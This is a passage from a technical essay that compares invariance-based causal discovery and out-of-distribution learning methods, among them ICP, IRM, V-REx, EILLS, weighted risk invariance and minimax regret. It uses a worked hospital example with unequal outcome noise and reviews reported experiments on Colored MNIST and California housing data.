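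One result does resemble the hospital example. For one of the target variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 lowered the method's power. The authors attribute this to small errors in the fitted functions, which become statistically significant in a large sample and make the test reject the true set of causes. Unequal noise has the same effect, because more data makes it easier to detect a difference in noise that is unrelated to the choice of causes.

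### Two kinds of covariance test

Some versions of ICP test a covariance, which can mean testing either of two hypotheses that give opposite results here. Kook and colleagues extended ICP to counts, categories and censored outcomes. Their main test checks whether the model's residuals covary with the environment label, after adjusting for the inputs. For the dose, the average residual is zero in both hospitals, so the covariance is zero and the dose passes the test.

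Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, instead compare the covariance matrices of the residuals between environments. Their method can handle several outcomes at once, and its hypothesis is

$$\Sigma_1 = \Sigma_2 = \dots = \Sigma_k.$$

Among the sets that pass, it chooses the one with the best average fit after a penalty for size. In a simulation with two outcomes, eight observed inputs and three hidden variables, it recovered the correct structure in 92% of 50 runs. The theory behind the test assumes the noise covariance is the same in every environment.

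With a single outcome, the matrices reduce to the residual variances. These are 1 and 4 for the dose, which fails, and 0.67 and 0.83 for the prescription. With 100 patients per hospital, a variance test at the 5% level keeps the prescription about 80% of the time and almost never keeps the dose. A test that compares only variances is therefore the worst choice when the noise is unequal, because it ignores the coefficients, the part of the model that stays the same.

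The table summarizes the hypotheses.

| Test | Hypothesis about a set of inputs | Accepts the dose in A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Chow test in ICP | Same coefficients and same residual variance | No |
| t-test and F-test on pooled residuals | Same mean and variance of residuals | No |
| Robust Wald test | Same intercept and slopes | Yes |
| Invariant target prediction | The environment does not improve predictions of Y | Yes |
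| Invariant residual distribution | Same distribution of pooled residuals | No |
| Conditional quantiles | Same share of outcomes above each predicted quantile | Only at the median |
| Residual–environment covariance | Residuals do not covary with the environment | Yes |
| Equal residual covariances | Same covariance matrix of residuals | No |

### What the tolerant tests give up

ICP reports only the variables that appear in every set it keeps, so it can keep the dose without reporting it. In the original example, the average reading is zero in both hospitals, so the empty set also passes any test that compares only averages. The Wald test therefore keeps both the empty set and the set containing only the dose. Their intersection is empty, so ICP again reports no cause, even though it now keeps a correct set.

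A test that compares only the average residuals from the pooled regression is even weaker. All four sets pass because their residuals average zero in both hospitals, even though the slope of the prescription changes.

An ICP version based on averages can identify a cause only if the average outcome differs between environments. Otherwise, the empty set passes, however much the spread of the doses changes. The full version of ICP can use a change in spread, because a wider range of doses increases the variance of the readings. In the simulations with ten causes, every variable had mean zero in every environment, so a version based on averages would have found no causes.

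Suppose instead that hospital B prescribes higher doses, so that X1 has mean 2 there and mean 0 in A. The average reading in B is then also 2, so the test rejects the empty set. The best regression on the prescription alone is 0.67 X2 in A and 0.33 + 0.83 X2 in B, so the Wald test rejects that set too. It also rejects the two inputs together, because their weights still differ between the hospitals. The only set not rejected is the dose by itself, so ICP reports the dose. With 100 patients per hospital, this happens in roughly 93% of data sets.

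The test of average residuals keeps two sets, the dose alone and both inputs together. It keeps the second because a regression on both inputs has an average residual of zero in each hospital, even after the shift. The two sets share only the dose, so this test also reports the dose.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues propose reporting *defining sets* when the intersection is empty. A defining set is a smallest group of inputs that shares at least one member with every set ICP keeps. In data on fertility rates from six continents, ICP kept three sets with no input in common, but each contained either infant mortality or under-five mortality. They could therefore conclude, under the method's assumptions, that at least one of the two was a cause. Defining sets do not help in the original hospital example, because ICP keeps the empty set there and no group of inputs can share a member with it.

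### Conditions on the regression errors

ICP reports nothing when both the empty set and the dose pass. Several newer methods instead choose the set that predicts best among those that pass, so they can find the dose in the original example even with no difference in the average reading.

These methods use the first-order conditions of least squares. When a regression is the best linear one for its inputs, its errors have zero covariance with each of those inputs. Environment-invariant least squares (EILLS), the method that Fan and colleagues developed, requires a single set of coefficients to satisfy these conditions in every environment. For the two inputs here, its penalty is

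$$J = \sum_e \sum_{j\ \text{used}} \big(E_e[(Y - \alpha X_1 - \beta X_2)\,X_j]\big)^2.$$

The inner sum includes only inputs with nonzero weight. As in IRM, outcome noise does not contribute to the causal predictor's penalty.

EILLS adds a penalty, γJ, to the sum of the risks. In the original example, the only linear predictors with zero penalty are the causal predictor and the zero predictor, the same two that satisfy IRM's constraint. Like IRM, EILLS ranks the causal one higher. Once γ exceeds about 17, no predictor that uses the prescription has a lower objective than the causal predictor, so the solution is exactly α = 1 and β = 0.

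EILLS also avoids the wrong predictor X2 − 0.2 X1, which IRMv1 accepts when Var(N2) = 0.16. In each hospital, IRMv1 imposes one condition, while EILLS imposes one for each input the predictor uses. The predictor's errors have a covariance of 0.2 with the dose in each hospital, so EILLS penalizes the predictor.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the idea to nonlinear functions. They train a predictor g together with an opposing function f for each environment, which searches for a pattern in g's errors. The objective is

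$$\min_g \max_{f_e} \sum_e R_e(g) + \gamma \sum_e E_e\big[(Y - g(X))\,f_e(X) - \tfrac{1}{2} f_e(X)^2\big].$$

Each f may use only the inputs that g uses. If f can be any function of them, the best f is the gap between the expected outcome in that environment and g's prediction. The penalty then equals half the average squared gap, summed over environments.

The causal predictor has no gap in either hospital. For the effect-only predictor, the gap is a third of X2 in A and a sixth of X2 in B, which gives a penalty of 0.25, whereas V-REx's penalty for that predictor is zero. The condition also excludes the cubic predictor on which IRMv1 failed, because the expected reading given both dose and prescription differs between A and B.

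Gu and colleagues assume only that the expected outcome given the causes is stable, and allow the errors to have different variances in different environments. They prove that their method can work with two environments and, under their conditions, reach the same rate of error as a regression on the known causes. They also criticize testing methods such as ICP for missing important variables or returning an empty set.

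Choosing the best predictor among the stable ones can also include an input that is not a cause. Suppose the noise is equal in the two hospitals and only the variance of the dose differs, at 1 in A and 4 in B. The two inputs together then satisfy the conditions of EILLS and of Gu and colleagues' method, as well as IRM's, and predict better than the dose alone, so EILLS and Gu and colleagues' method both include the prescription. The original ICP accepts both the dose alone and the two inputs together, and correctly reports their intersection, the dose. Which approach is safer therefore depends on whether the hospitals differ in outcome noise or only in their inputs.

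### When a method adds equal risks to the conditions

Causal Dantzig, a method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, also starts from regression errors, but it can fail when noise is unequal. It requires the covariance between the errors and each input to be equal across environments. The covariance need not be zero, so the method can handle some hidden common causes. In A and B, however, the causal predictor's error is NY, whose covariance with the prescription is 1 in A and 4 in B. The causal predictor therefore fails the condition, and only predictors with β = 1 satisfy it.

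A method from October 2026 has a similar problem. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, use an optimization technique that can find the best set of inputs without trying every combination. For two environments, they score a set by

$$I(S) = \lVert b_A - b_B \rVert^2 + \rho\,(\nu_A - \nu_B)^2,$$

where b is the vector of least-squares coefficients for that set in each environment and ν is the resulting risk. A lower score means a more stable set, and the default value of ρ is 1.

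| Set of inputs | Coefficient part | Risk part | Score at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Dose | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Prescription | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Dose and prescription | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The dose, which is the true cause, has the worst score, tied with the empty set, and the prescription has the best. The method's estimator adds γ times this score and a penalty for each input to the average prediction error. The prescription also has the lower prediction error, 0.78 compared with 2.5, so the estimator ranks it above the dose at every value of γ. The method makes the same mistake as V-REx, even though it also checks the coefficients.

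Zhang and colleagues also propose a test of individual inputs. For each input, they take the lowest score among the sets that leave it out, and treat a high value as evidence that the input is a cause. This value is 9 for the prescription and 0.06 for the dose. The test would therefore select the prescription before the dose, and with enough data it would select both, unless the researcher first checks that at least one set is stable.

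Their model gives the outcome noise the same distribution in every environment, so the risk condition eliminates some wrong sets that have stable coefficients. The coefficient condition corrects a weakness of ICP's faster test, which can miss a change of slope. In one of their examples, a non-causal input has a slope of 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, but the residuals from the pooled regression have the same distribution in both. ICP therefore accepts the set containing only that input and fails to report the true cause.

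If the noise may be unequal, the natural correction is to set ρ to zero, which leaves only the coefficients. In the example, the estimator then chooses the dose once γ exceeds about 62. However, the tuning procedure that Zhang and colleagues recommend would probably not find this setting, because it leaves out one environment at a time and chooses the values that give the lowest prediction error in the omitted environment. A regression on the prescription, fitted in one hospital and applied in the other, has an average error of 0.88, compared with 2.5 for a regression on the dose. As long as physicians in all the training hospitals prescribe in the same way, this procedure favors settings that keep the prescription.

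## Can noise that follows the same rule everywhere cause the same failure?

It can, if the noisy cases are more common in some environments than in others. In the example so far, hospital B's readings were noisier for every patient. Suppose instead that both hospitals use the same device, which is less accurate on older patients, so full-distribution invariance holds given dose and age. If B treats more older patients, the causal predictor again has higher risk at B.

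Let the outcome noise have variance 0 for young patients and 5 for old ones. Hospital A has 80% young and 20% old patients, and B has the reverse. The causal predictor's risks are

$$R_A = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1, \qquad R_B = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.$$

These are the same risks as in the original two-environment example. If age is unrelated to the dose and changes only the spread of the readings, the variances and covariances of dose, reading and prescription also match. All the earlier results about linear predictors of the form αX1 + βX2 therefore still hold, and V-REx again approaches the effect-only predictor.

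Giving V-REx the age column doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the predictor may also add a separate constant for each age group. The dose alone would predict young patients' readings exactly, but with a large penalty, V-REx puts 5/6 of the weight on the prescription and shifts every young patient's prediction by about 0.37. This shift adds error, which raises the risk more in A because A has more young patients, and so brings both risks to 0.83.

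The difference between the causal predictor's two risks is the difference in the share of old patients (0.6) times the difference in noise between age groups (5), so the risks are equal if either difference is zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the second difference zero by assuming that the noise does not depend on the inputs. In a footnote, it mentions the alternative of a fixed input distribution, but calls this hard to motivate when environments arise from interventions on the inputs. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) likewise limits the equal-risk property to a special case, linear models in which environments differ by additive shifts.

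### Comparing similar patients

Within each age group, the causal predictor has the same risk in both hospitals, 0 for the young and 5 for the old. Only the mix of ages differs, so a fair comparison should give both hospitals the same mix. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to propose weighted risk invariance (WRI) for this combination of input-dependent noise and shifting inputs.

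Write C for the causal features and p_e(C) for their density in environment e. WRI multiplies each patient's loss by the density of that patient's causal features in the other hospital:

$$R_{A,B}(f) = E_A[p_B(C)\,\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad R_{B,A}(f) = E_B[p_A(C)\,\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The dose has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the weights in the example don't need to depend on it. In A, young patients have a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2, and old patients have a share of 0.2 and a weight of 0.8. Share times weight is therefore 0.16 for each group, and the same is true in B. The causal predictor's weighted risk is 0.16 × 0 + 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 in each hospital.

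The method adds the squared differences between these weighted risks to the training objective:

$$J(f) = \sum_e R_e(f) + \gamma \sum_{i \neq j} \big(R_{i,j}(f) - R_{j,i}(f)\big)^2.$$

If all the weights were equal, this would be the V-REx penalty up to a constant factor.

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, any predictor based only on causal features has equal weighted risks across environments, even if it fits poorly. This holds if the distribution of Y given C is the same everywhere and the effect features depend on the causes only through Y. In the proof, averaging over the effect features, which the predictor doesn't use, leaves the expected loss at each value of C multiplied by p_A(C)p_B(C). Both factors are the same in the two environments.

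C has to include age, even though age changes only the spread of the readings. Weights based on dose alone would leave the causal predictor's risks in a 1 to 4 ratio.

The proposition also holds for other weights that give the causal features the same weighted distribution in both environments. For example, we could leave A unweighted and multiply each loss in B by p_A(C)/p_B(C), which multiplies a young patient's loss in B by 4 and an old patient's by 1/4. Wong and colleagues prefer the density weights because these ratios can become very large when a kind of patient is rare in one environment, so that a few patients dominate the estimate.

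### What equal weighted risks can identify

The proposition does not guarantee that a predictor with equal weighted risks ignores the effect features. In hospitals A and B, every linear predictor has equal weighted risks, because physicians prescribe the same way at both and all risks therefore match within each age group. The penalty is always zero, so WRI returns the ERM solution, which puts 5/7 of the weight on the prescription. This is better than V-REx's result here, but it doesn't find the cause.

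Finding the predictor that ignores the prescription requires data in which prescribing differs between environments. If the noise in the prescription has variance 1 in A and 2 in B, the weighted risks differ by 0.32β², which is zero only if β = 0, meaning that the predictor ignores the prescription.

| Method | Weight on dose (α) | Weight on prescription (β) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.375 | 0.625 |
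| V-REx, large penalty | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| WRI, large penalty | 1 | 0 |

Theorem 1 in the paper covers linear regression where the outcome Y is a linear function of its causes plus normal noise, and each effect feature is a multiple of Y plus noise. That multiple and the noise in the effect feature can differ between environments. If there are more environments than effect features and the environments differ in enough directions (a condition called *general position*), every linear predictor with equal weighted risks gives the effects zero weight.

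The theorem assumes constant outcome noise, so it does not cover the problem that motivates the method. This gap looks minor, because the proof seems to require only that the noise average to zero at every value of the causes.

The number of environments matters more. The appendix's definition of general position also requires the number of pairs of environments to exceed twice the number of effect features, so even one effect feature requires at least three environments. With only two, WRI can fail. Suppose the prescription noise has variance 1 in both hospitals, but physicians in B respond twice as strongly, so X2 = 2Y + N2 there. WRI then selects the predictor 0.44 X1 + 0.58 X2, because its weighted risks are equal and its average risk is 0.67, compared with 2.5 for the causal predictor.

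### Learning the weights

WRI requires the density of the causal features, but a researcher who knew which features were causal would not need the method. Reweighting on all the inputs instead, so that dose, age and prescription together have the same distribution in both hospitals, can create a difference in risk where none existed.

Suppose the outcome noise is normal with variance 1 for every patient, and the prescription noise is normal with variance 1 in A and 2 in B. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both hospitals. Prescriptions far from what the dose would suggest are more common in B, so reweighting A to match B gives more weight to A's patients with such prescriptions. Because the physician responded to the reading, those patients also tend to have readings far from the expected value. Weights that depend on an effect of the outcome, such as the prescription, therefore select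 patients partly by their outcome noise. The causal predictor's risk rises to 1.25 in the reweighted data from A, while its risk in B stays at 1.

Wong and colleagues therefore learn the causal features and their densities together. Their model turns the inputs into a representation and predicts from that, and each environment has its own density model for the representation. Training alternates between two steps:

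1. Hold the density models fixed and update the predictor, using the average loss and the WRI penalty.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and update the density models.

Another term in the objective rewards high densities at the observed data. Without it, the density models could remove the penalty by setting all the weights to zero.

The paper offers no guarantee that this procedure converges to the causal features, but it reports an encouraging test with one cause and one effect feature, both normally distributed. The weights came from the exact density of the model's two scaled features, including the effect. Training still reduced the effect's weight to zero, even when the predictor started with all its weight on the effect. Images are harder because the density must be estimated. The size of the penalty also varies so much during training that the researchers had to limit the range of the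 densities and rescale the penalty.

### Experiments with colored digits

The main experiments change Colored MNIST so that label noise depends on the digit. The original task mislabels 25% of examples regardless of digit. In the first modified version, labels are wrong 5% of the time for the easy digits (0, 1, 5 and 6) and 25% of the time for the other, hard digits. In the second, the mix of digits also shifts. The first training environment receives 65% of the easy digits, the second 5% and the test environment the remaining 30%, and hard digits fill each environment to the same size.

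If all ten digits are about equally common, easy digits make up 78% of the first training environment and 6% of the second. A predictor that uses only the digit then has error rates of about 9% and 24%. If color is wrong 20% and 10% of the time, as in the original task, the color predictor has a lower average error rate and a lower variance between environments. V-REx with error rate as the risk would therefore select the color predictor at every penalty weight.

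Wong and colleagues first computed the penalties on an idealized version, where the only inputs are the digit's value and color. The table lists the penalties in thousandths.

| Penalty | Mix of digits | Digit predictor | Color predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Same | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| V-REx | Shifted | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| WRI | Same | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| WRI | Shifted | 0.0 | 0.8 |

With the shift, V-REx penalizes the digit predictor more than the color predictor, while WRI still gives the digit predictor no penalty. But V-REx's penalty on the color predictor falls from 5.4 to 0.4, although moving digits between environments should not change how well color predicts the label. If that penalty had stayed at 5.4, V-REx would still have penalized the digit predictor less. The calculation with error rates supports the paper's conclusion, but the drop in the color penalty needs an explanation.

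On the images themselves, the methods had the following accuracies in the test environment, averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Shifted mix |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 |

The best possible accuracy from the digit alone is about 83% without the shift and 82% with it. V-REx loses 9 points when the mix shifts, while WRI loses almost nothing. IRM loses 6 points, which is about the size of its uncertainty. WRI leads V-REx by almost 8 points even without the shift, where both penalties are zero for the digit predictor. So about half of its 16.5-point lead with the shift probably has a cause other than the shift, such as easier optimization.

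For every method, Wong and colleagues selected models using validation data from the test environment. They did this because selecting on data from the training environments assumes that the test data come from a similar distribution, and they want a method for cases where this is false. But a researcher preparing a model for an unknown hospital has no data from that hospital to select with, so the accuracies show what each method can reach with good settings rather than what it would achieve in use.

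A shift in the inputs alone can favor V-REx over IRM. An earlier experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also varied the mix of digits between environments, but with the same label noise for every digit, and V-REx did better than IRM. In a random search over 340 settings at a strong imbalance, V-REx beat chance in 23.7% of the settings, while IRM never did.

Other results for WRI are weaker. In a simulation with five classes, ten causal features and ten effect features, WRI led V-REx by 3.4 points when the causal features had the same means in every environment. At the largest shift in those means, it fell slightly behind, at 56.1% against 56.8%, although WRI is meant to handle this kind of shift. This may be because the environments overlapped less, and WRI gives almost no weight to cases that occur in only one environment. On natural-image benchmarks, its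 advantage was small.

The learned densities also seem to be rough estimates. On the original Colored MNIST, Wong and colleagues used them to distinguish normal digits from mirrored ones. Given one of each, the density model would rank the normal digit higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why IRM needs more data

IRM doesn't need the weights if it has enough data. In the example with young and old patients, IRMv1 selects the causal predictor, as it did when B's device was worse for everyone.

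With limited data, input-dependent noise can make the gradient harder to estimate. Suppose the dose is normal with variance 1, and the standard deviation of the outcome noise equals the absolute value of the dose. The noise has an average variance of 1, but it is largest at the largest doses, where it affects the gradient most. The causal predictor's estimated gradient therefore has three times the sampling variance it would have with constant noise of variance 1, so the researcher needs three times as many patients for the same precision.

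Increasing the penalty does not fix the problem. Kamath and colleagues point out that with a finite sample, very likely no predictor satisfies the original IRM constraint exactly. IRMv1 allows small violations at a fixed penalty weight, but probably stops allowing them as the weight grows.

Wong and colleagues give another reason. IRMv1 averages the gradient over a whole environment, so if only a few cases show that a predictor relies on an effect feature, those cases barely change the average. In one of their simulations, WRI quickly converged to a predictor that ignored the effect feature, while IRM's predictor still relied on it as the sample grew. This explanation is incomplete because the paper proves no bound on how much data either method needs, and WRI's penalty also uses averages.

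Sample size may not explain all of IRM's errors either. In another of their simulations, the label is 1 when the cause plus standard normal noise is above zero. The cause has a standard deviation of 2 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other, so the second has more cases near the boundary. The best classifier based on the cause is wrong about 15% of the time in the first and 35% in the second. A linear model can't match the true label probabilities exactly, and its best slope differs between the two environments, so the linear causal predictor would not quite satisfy IRMv1's condition even with unlimited data. It would still have equal weighted risks, because Proposition 1 does not require a good fit.

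Ahuja and colleagues prove that when the distribution of Y given all the inputs is the same in every environment, ERM and IRM reach the same solution and need similar amounts of data, even if the inputs shift. That condition fails whenever the relation between Y and an effect feature changes across environments.

### When the noise rule itself differs

Return to the original hospitals, where the noise variance is 1 for every patient in A and 4 for every patient in B. Weighting doesn't help here. For the causal predictor g, the difference between the weighted risks is

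$$R_{B,A}(g) - R_{A,B}(g) = \int p_A(c)\,p_B(c)\,\big[\sigma_B^2(c) - \sigma_A^2(c)\big]\,dc.$$

The difference is zero when both hospitals follow the same noise rule. If B is noisier at every value of the causes, the difference is positive wherever the hospitals overlap, and only giving every patient zero weight can remove it. For a general linear predictor in the original example, the difference is a constant times 3(1 − β)², just as in V-REx, so WRI with a large penalty also approaches the effect-only predictor.

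What the hospitals record can determine which of the two problems a researcher has. If the file has no age column, the noise at a given dose has variance 1 in A and 4 in B, and the researcher cannot tell from dose, reading and prescription that both hospitals follow the same rule. The input-dependent noise is then unequal across environments, which WRI cannot correct.

The method of Yang and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It creates artificial environments by reweighting the data within one hospital according to the predicted value, and penalizes differences in risk between these environments. A device that is worse for every patient in B causes no difficulty, because the method compares risks only within a hospital. But if readings become noisier as the dose increases, the causal predictor's error changes with its prediction, and the method penalizes that predictor even when the data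 come from a single hospital.

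## Can a risk penalty be corrected for unequal noise?

Reweighting patients doesn't help when hospital B's device is worse for every patient. A more direct fix is to remove the noise's contribution from each hospital's risk before applying the penalty.

This works if the researcher knows the noise. Subtract the outcome noise variance, 1 in A and 4 in B, from each hospital's risk. The difference between the corrected risks is then

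$$3(1-\beta)^2 - 3,$$

which is zero at β = 0 and at β = 2. The best predictor with β = 0 is the causal one, with risks of 1 and 4, while the best with β = 2 has risks of 5 and 8. V-REx with a large penalty therefore selects the causal predictor. In effect, the subtraction restores the assumption behind the recovery theorem of Eastwood and colleagues, that the causal predictor scores the same everywhere.

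The correction depends only on the difference between the two noise variances, which a researcher can sometimes measure. If patients' true pressures vary equally around the expected value in both hospitals and only the devices differ, the researcher can estimate how much more error B's device adds by taking a few repeated readings of the same patients. The estimate needn't be perfect, because a 20% error in the difference leaves a weight of only about 0.1, positive or negative, on the prescription.

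Such measurements are usually unavailable, and estimating the outcome noise from the residuals requires knowing the causes, but finding the causes is the original problem. Corrections that people have proposed or might try therefore use quantities computable from the training data. The table gives each predictor's score in A and then in B.

| Score | Causal | Effect-only | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
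| Risk | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 5 |
| Risk minus Var(Y) | −1, −1 | −1, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Risk divided by the predictor's own residual variance | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Risk minus the best risk with all inputs | 0.5, 3.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | 1.5, 4.2 |
| Risk minus the best risk from rescaling the same predictor | 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0, 0 |

### Subtracting the variance of the outcome

The variance of Y is easy to estimate, and it contains the outcome noise:

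$$\mathrm{Var}_e(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_e(g(C)) + \sigma_e^2.$$

Subtracting Var(Y) from the causal predictor's risk leaves −Var(g(C)), the negative of the variance that the causes explain. In the two-environment example this is −1 in both hospitals, because the doses have the same spread. Var(Y) and the noise variance both rise by 3 from A to B, so subtracting Var(Y) has the same effect on the penalty as subtracting the noise variance itself. The penalty now moves weight from the effect to the cause. At γ = 10, V-REx gives a weight of 0.94 to the dose and 0.06 to the prescription.

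The correction fails as soon as the spread of the doses changes too. Let both Var(N1) and Var(NY) be 1 in A and 4 in B. The causal predictor then scores −1 in A and −4 in B. For the corrected risks to be equal, a predictor must satisfy

$$(1-\alpha-\beta)^2 + (1-\beta)^2 = 2.$$

The sum of the two risks on this curve is 10 + 2β², which is smallest at β = 0, where α is either 0 or 2. V-REx with a large penalty therefore either ignores the dose or doubles its effect. The zero predictor is always a candidate under this correction, because its risk is Var(Y) and its corrected risk is zero in every environment.

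The subtraction can also make V-REx fail on a problem that plain V-REx solves. If the outcome noise is 1 in both hospitals, and the variances of the dose and of the prescription noise both rise from 1 to 4 between them, plain V-REx finds the causal predictor. After the subtraction, the causal predictor scores −1 in one hospital and −4 in the other, while the effect-only predictor scores −1 in both, so V-REx selects the effect-only predictor.

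*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests this baseline on the simulated tasks with ten causes and ten effects. The paper's cross-reference for the formula points to a different equation, but subtraction is the natural reading. The table compares the average squared errors of the weights in three of the unscrambled tasks.

| Noise that varies | Hidden common cause | Causes, plain | Causes, with baseline | Effects, plain | Effects, with baseline |
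|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | No | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| In the effects | Yes | 0.004 | 0.92 | 0.004 | 1.11 |
| In the outcome | No | 0.039 | 0.77 | 19.15 | 1.04 |

The plain method was nearly exact in the first two tasks, but using the baseline made it inaccurate. In the third, the baseline cut the error on the effects from 19.15 to 1.04 but raised the error on the causes about twentyfold. In the scrambled tasks, the method with the baseline had errors between 0.86 and 0.94 on the weights that the program counted as causal.

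The changing spread of the causes is a likely reason, because the causes in these tasks vary more as the environment's noise grows. If every true weight is 1, the scalar calculation above predicts the effect-only predictor for the first task, with squared errors of 1 on the cause and 1 on the effect, which is close to the observed result. But the plain method's errors suggested true weights near 0.2, and with weights that small the same calculation predicts errors of at most 0.04. Perhaps the runs with the baseline used other weights, or perhaps the optimizer did not converge. The third task's results don't fit either, since the scalar model predicts no weight on the effects there. The experiment therefore confirms that the baseline does harm, but the scalar model only partly explains how.

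### Dividing instead of subtracting

If B's errors are larger because everything in B is noisier, it seems natural to divide each risk by a measure of scale. The choice of scale decides everything. Suppose we divide by the variance of the predictor's own residuals. A risk is the variance of the residuals plus the square of their mean, so

$$\frac{R_e(f)}{\mathrm{Var}_e(Y - f(X))} = 1 + \frac{\big(E_e[Y - f(X)]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_e(Y - f(X))}.$$

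Every variable in the example has mean zero, so every linear predictor without an intercept has a ratio of exactly 1 in both hospitals. The penalty is therefore always zero, and V-REx returns the ERM solution. The ratio would detect a predictor whose average error differs from zero in one hospital, but not one that relies on the prescription.

Dividing by Var(Y) gives the share of the outcome's variance that a predictor leaves unexplained. This score at least differs between predictors, but it is unequal for the causal predictor, which leaves half the variance unexplained in A and four fifths in B. The best predictor with equal shares puts a weight of 1/2 on each input and leaves a quarter unexplained in both hospitals. It is also A's own regression. A researcher who required the same R² in every hospital would therefore choose a predictor that puts half its weight on an effect of the outcome.

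Dividing each hospital's risk by its true noise variance would work. The causal predictor would then score 1 in both hospitals, and no other linear predictor would have equal scores. But this requires the full noise variance in each hospital, while subtraction requires only the difference, so repeated readings are not enough unless the device is the only source of noise.

### Regret against the best available predictor

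A better motivated correction takes the risk in each environment and subtracts the lowest risk that any predictor in some class can reach there. The difference is the *regret*. The subtraction removes any irreducible risk, because even the best predictor has it.

In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) propose minimizing the largest regret over the observed groups. For linear regression with unlimited data, they compare this with pooled least squares, group DRO (which minimizes the largest risk) and a method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann that maximizes the smallest explained variance. The last method is the minimax version of subtracting Var(Y).

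They criticize group DRO because a single group can determine the predictor. Let b_k be the regression coefficients in group k, and let σ_k² be the variance left unexplained by that regression. If σ_k² is at least as large as the risk of b_k in every other group, group DRO returns b_k. Hospital B meets this condition (0.8 against 0.68), which is why group DRO gave the same predictor as least squares on B alone.

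Freni and colleagues prove the nonlinear version. If the noisiest environment's noise variance is at least that of any other environment plus the average squared gap between the two regression functions, then the noisiest environment's regression function minimizes the maximum squared error. But they show that the maximum regret does not depend on the noise variances if the class of predictors contains each environment's true regression function. In that case, it equals the largest average squared gap between the predictor and any of those functions.

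Explained variance has a different weakness, which is that it favors slopes near zero. Mo and colleagues give an example with one input of variance 1 and two groups whose slopes are 1 and −1. Both explained variance and regret then give a slope of 0. Adding 0.5 to both group slopes moves the regret solution to 0.5, halfway between the groups, but leaves the explained-variance solution at 0. With group slopes of 4 and 2, regret gives 3 and explained variance gives 2. If any group has a slope of zero, explained variance gives zero regardless of the other groups' slopes.

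In the two hospitals, the lowest risks with all inputs are 0.5 and 0.8. For predictors with α = 1 − β, which are again the best choice at any β, the regrets are

$$2(\beta - \tfrac12)^2 \ \text{ in A}, \qquad 5(\beta - \tfrac45)^2 \ \text{ in B}.$$

The larger of the two hospitals' regrets is smallest where the regrets are equal, at β ≈ 0.68, and each is then about 0.07. Penalizing the variance of the regrets, as V-REx does with risks, gives the same predictor when the penalty is large.

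| Quantity whose maximum is minimized | Weight on dose (α) | Weight on prescription (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (group DRO) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Risk minus Var(Y) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The minimax version of the Var(Y) correction returns A's regression instead of B's. Regret gives a compromise between the two, which stops B from dominating, but it doesn't find the causal predictor, whose regrets of 0.5 and 3.2 are far larger than the compromise's. In hospital C, where the prescription is unrelated to the reading, the regret solution has a risk of 1.94, hardly better than ERM's 2.02.

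This doesn't contradict the description of regret in both papers as unaffected by unequal noise. There, "noise" means what remains after regressing Y on *all* the inputs, here 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B, and the claim is that changing this remainder has no effect if the regression functions and the inputs' distribution stay the same. Extra outcome noise in hospital B changes both, because it passes into the prescription and raises the prescription's weight in B's regression. If B's noise variance rises from 4 to 100, the minimax-regret weight on the prescription rises from 0.68 to 0.93. Regret is insensitive to unequal outcome noise only when none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome, and then there is much less need for an invariance method.

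Neither paper aims to find causes, so this is not an error in either. Freni and colleagues explicitly assume no causal structure and no invariant set of inputs. They aim for good performance in environments that resemble mixtures of the training ones, where regret has an advantage over squared error. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the largest training regret bounds the regret in any environment whose regression function is a mixture of the training functions, even when noise levels differ. The equivalent bound for squared error can fail, because a new environment may be noisier.

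The empirical evidence is thin, however. Freni and colleagues simulate environments that all have the same noise level, so their simulations don't test the case where regret should help most. They also train random forests on house values from 20,640 census block groups in California, treating the 25 largest counties as environments. They hold out each group of five neighbouring counties in turn, train on the other 20, and record the highest squared error among the five held out.

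| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Minimax squared error | Minimax risk minus E[Y²] | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.27 | 1.18 | 2.30 | 1.45 |
| II | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| III | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| IV | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| V | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.55 |

The forest trained on maximum squared error did better than the one trained on regret in four of the five groups, partly because the scoring also used maximum squared error. The forest in the fourth column, trained on the correction closest to subtracting Var(Y), did worse than the regret forest in every group, and Freni and colleagues note that it shrinks predictions toward zero. Minimax regret beat the ordinary forest only in group II. This gives a practitioner little reason to switch to minimax regret, though it doesn't refute the theory, since nobody knows how much of the difference between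 counties is noise.

### Regret against the same predictor, rescaled

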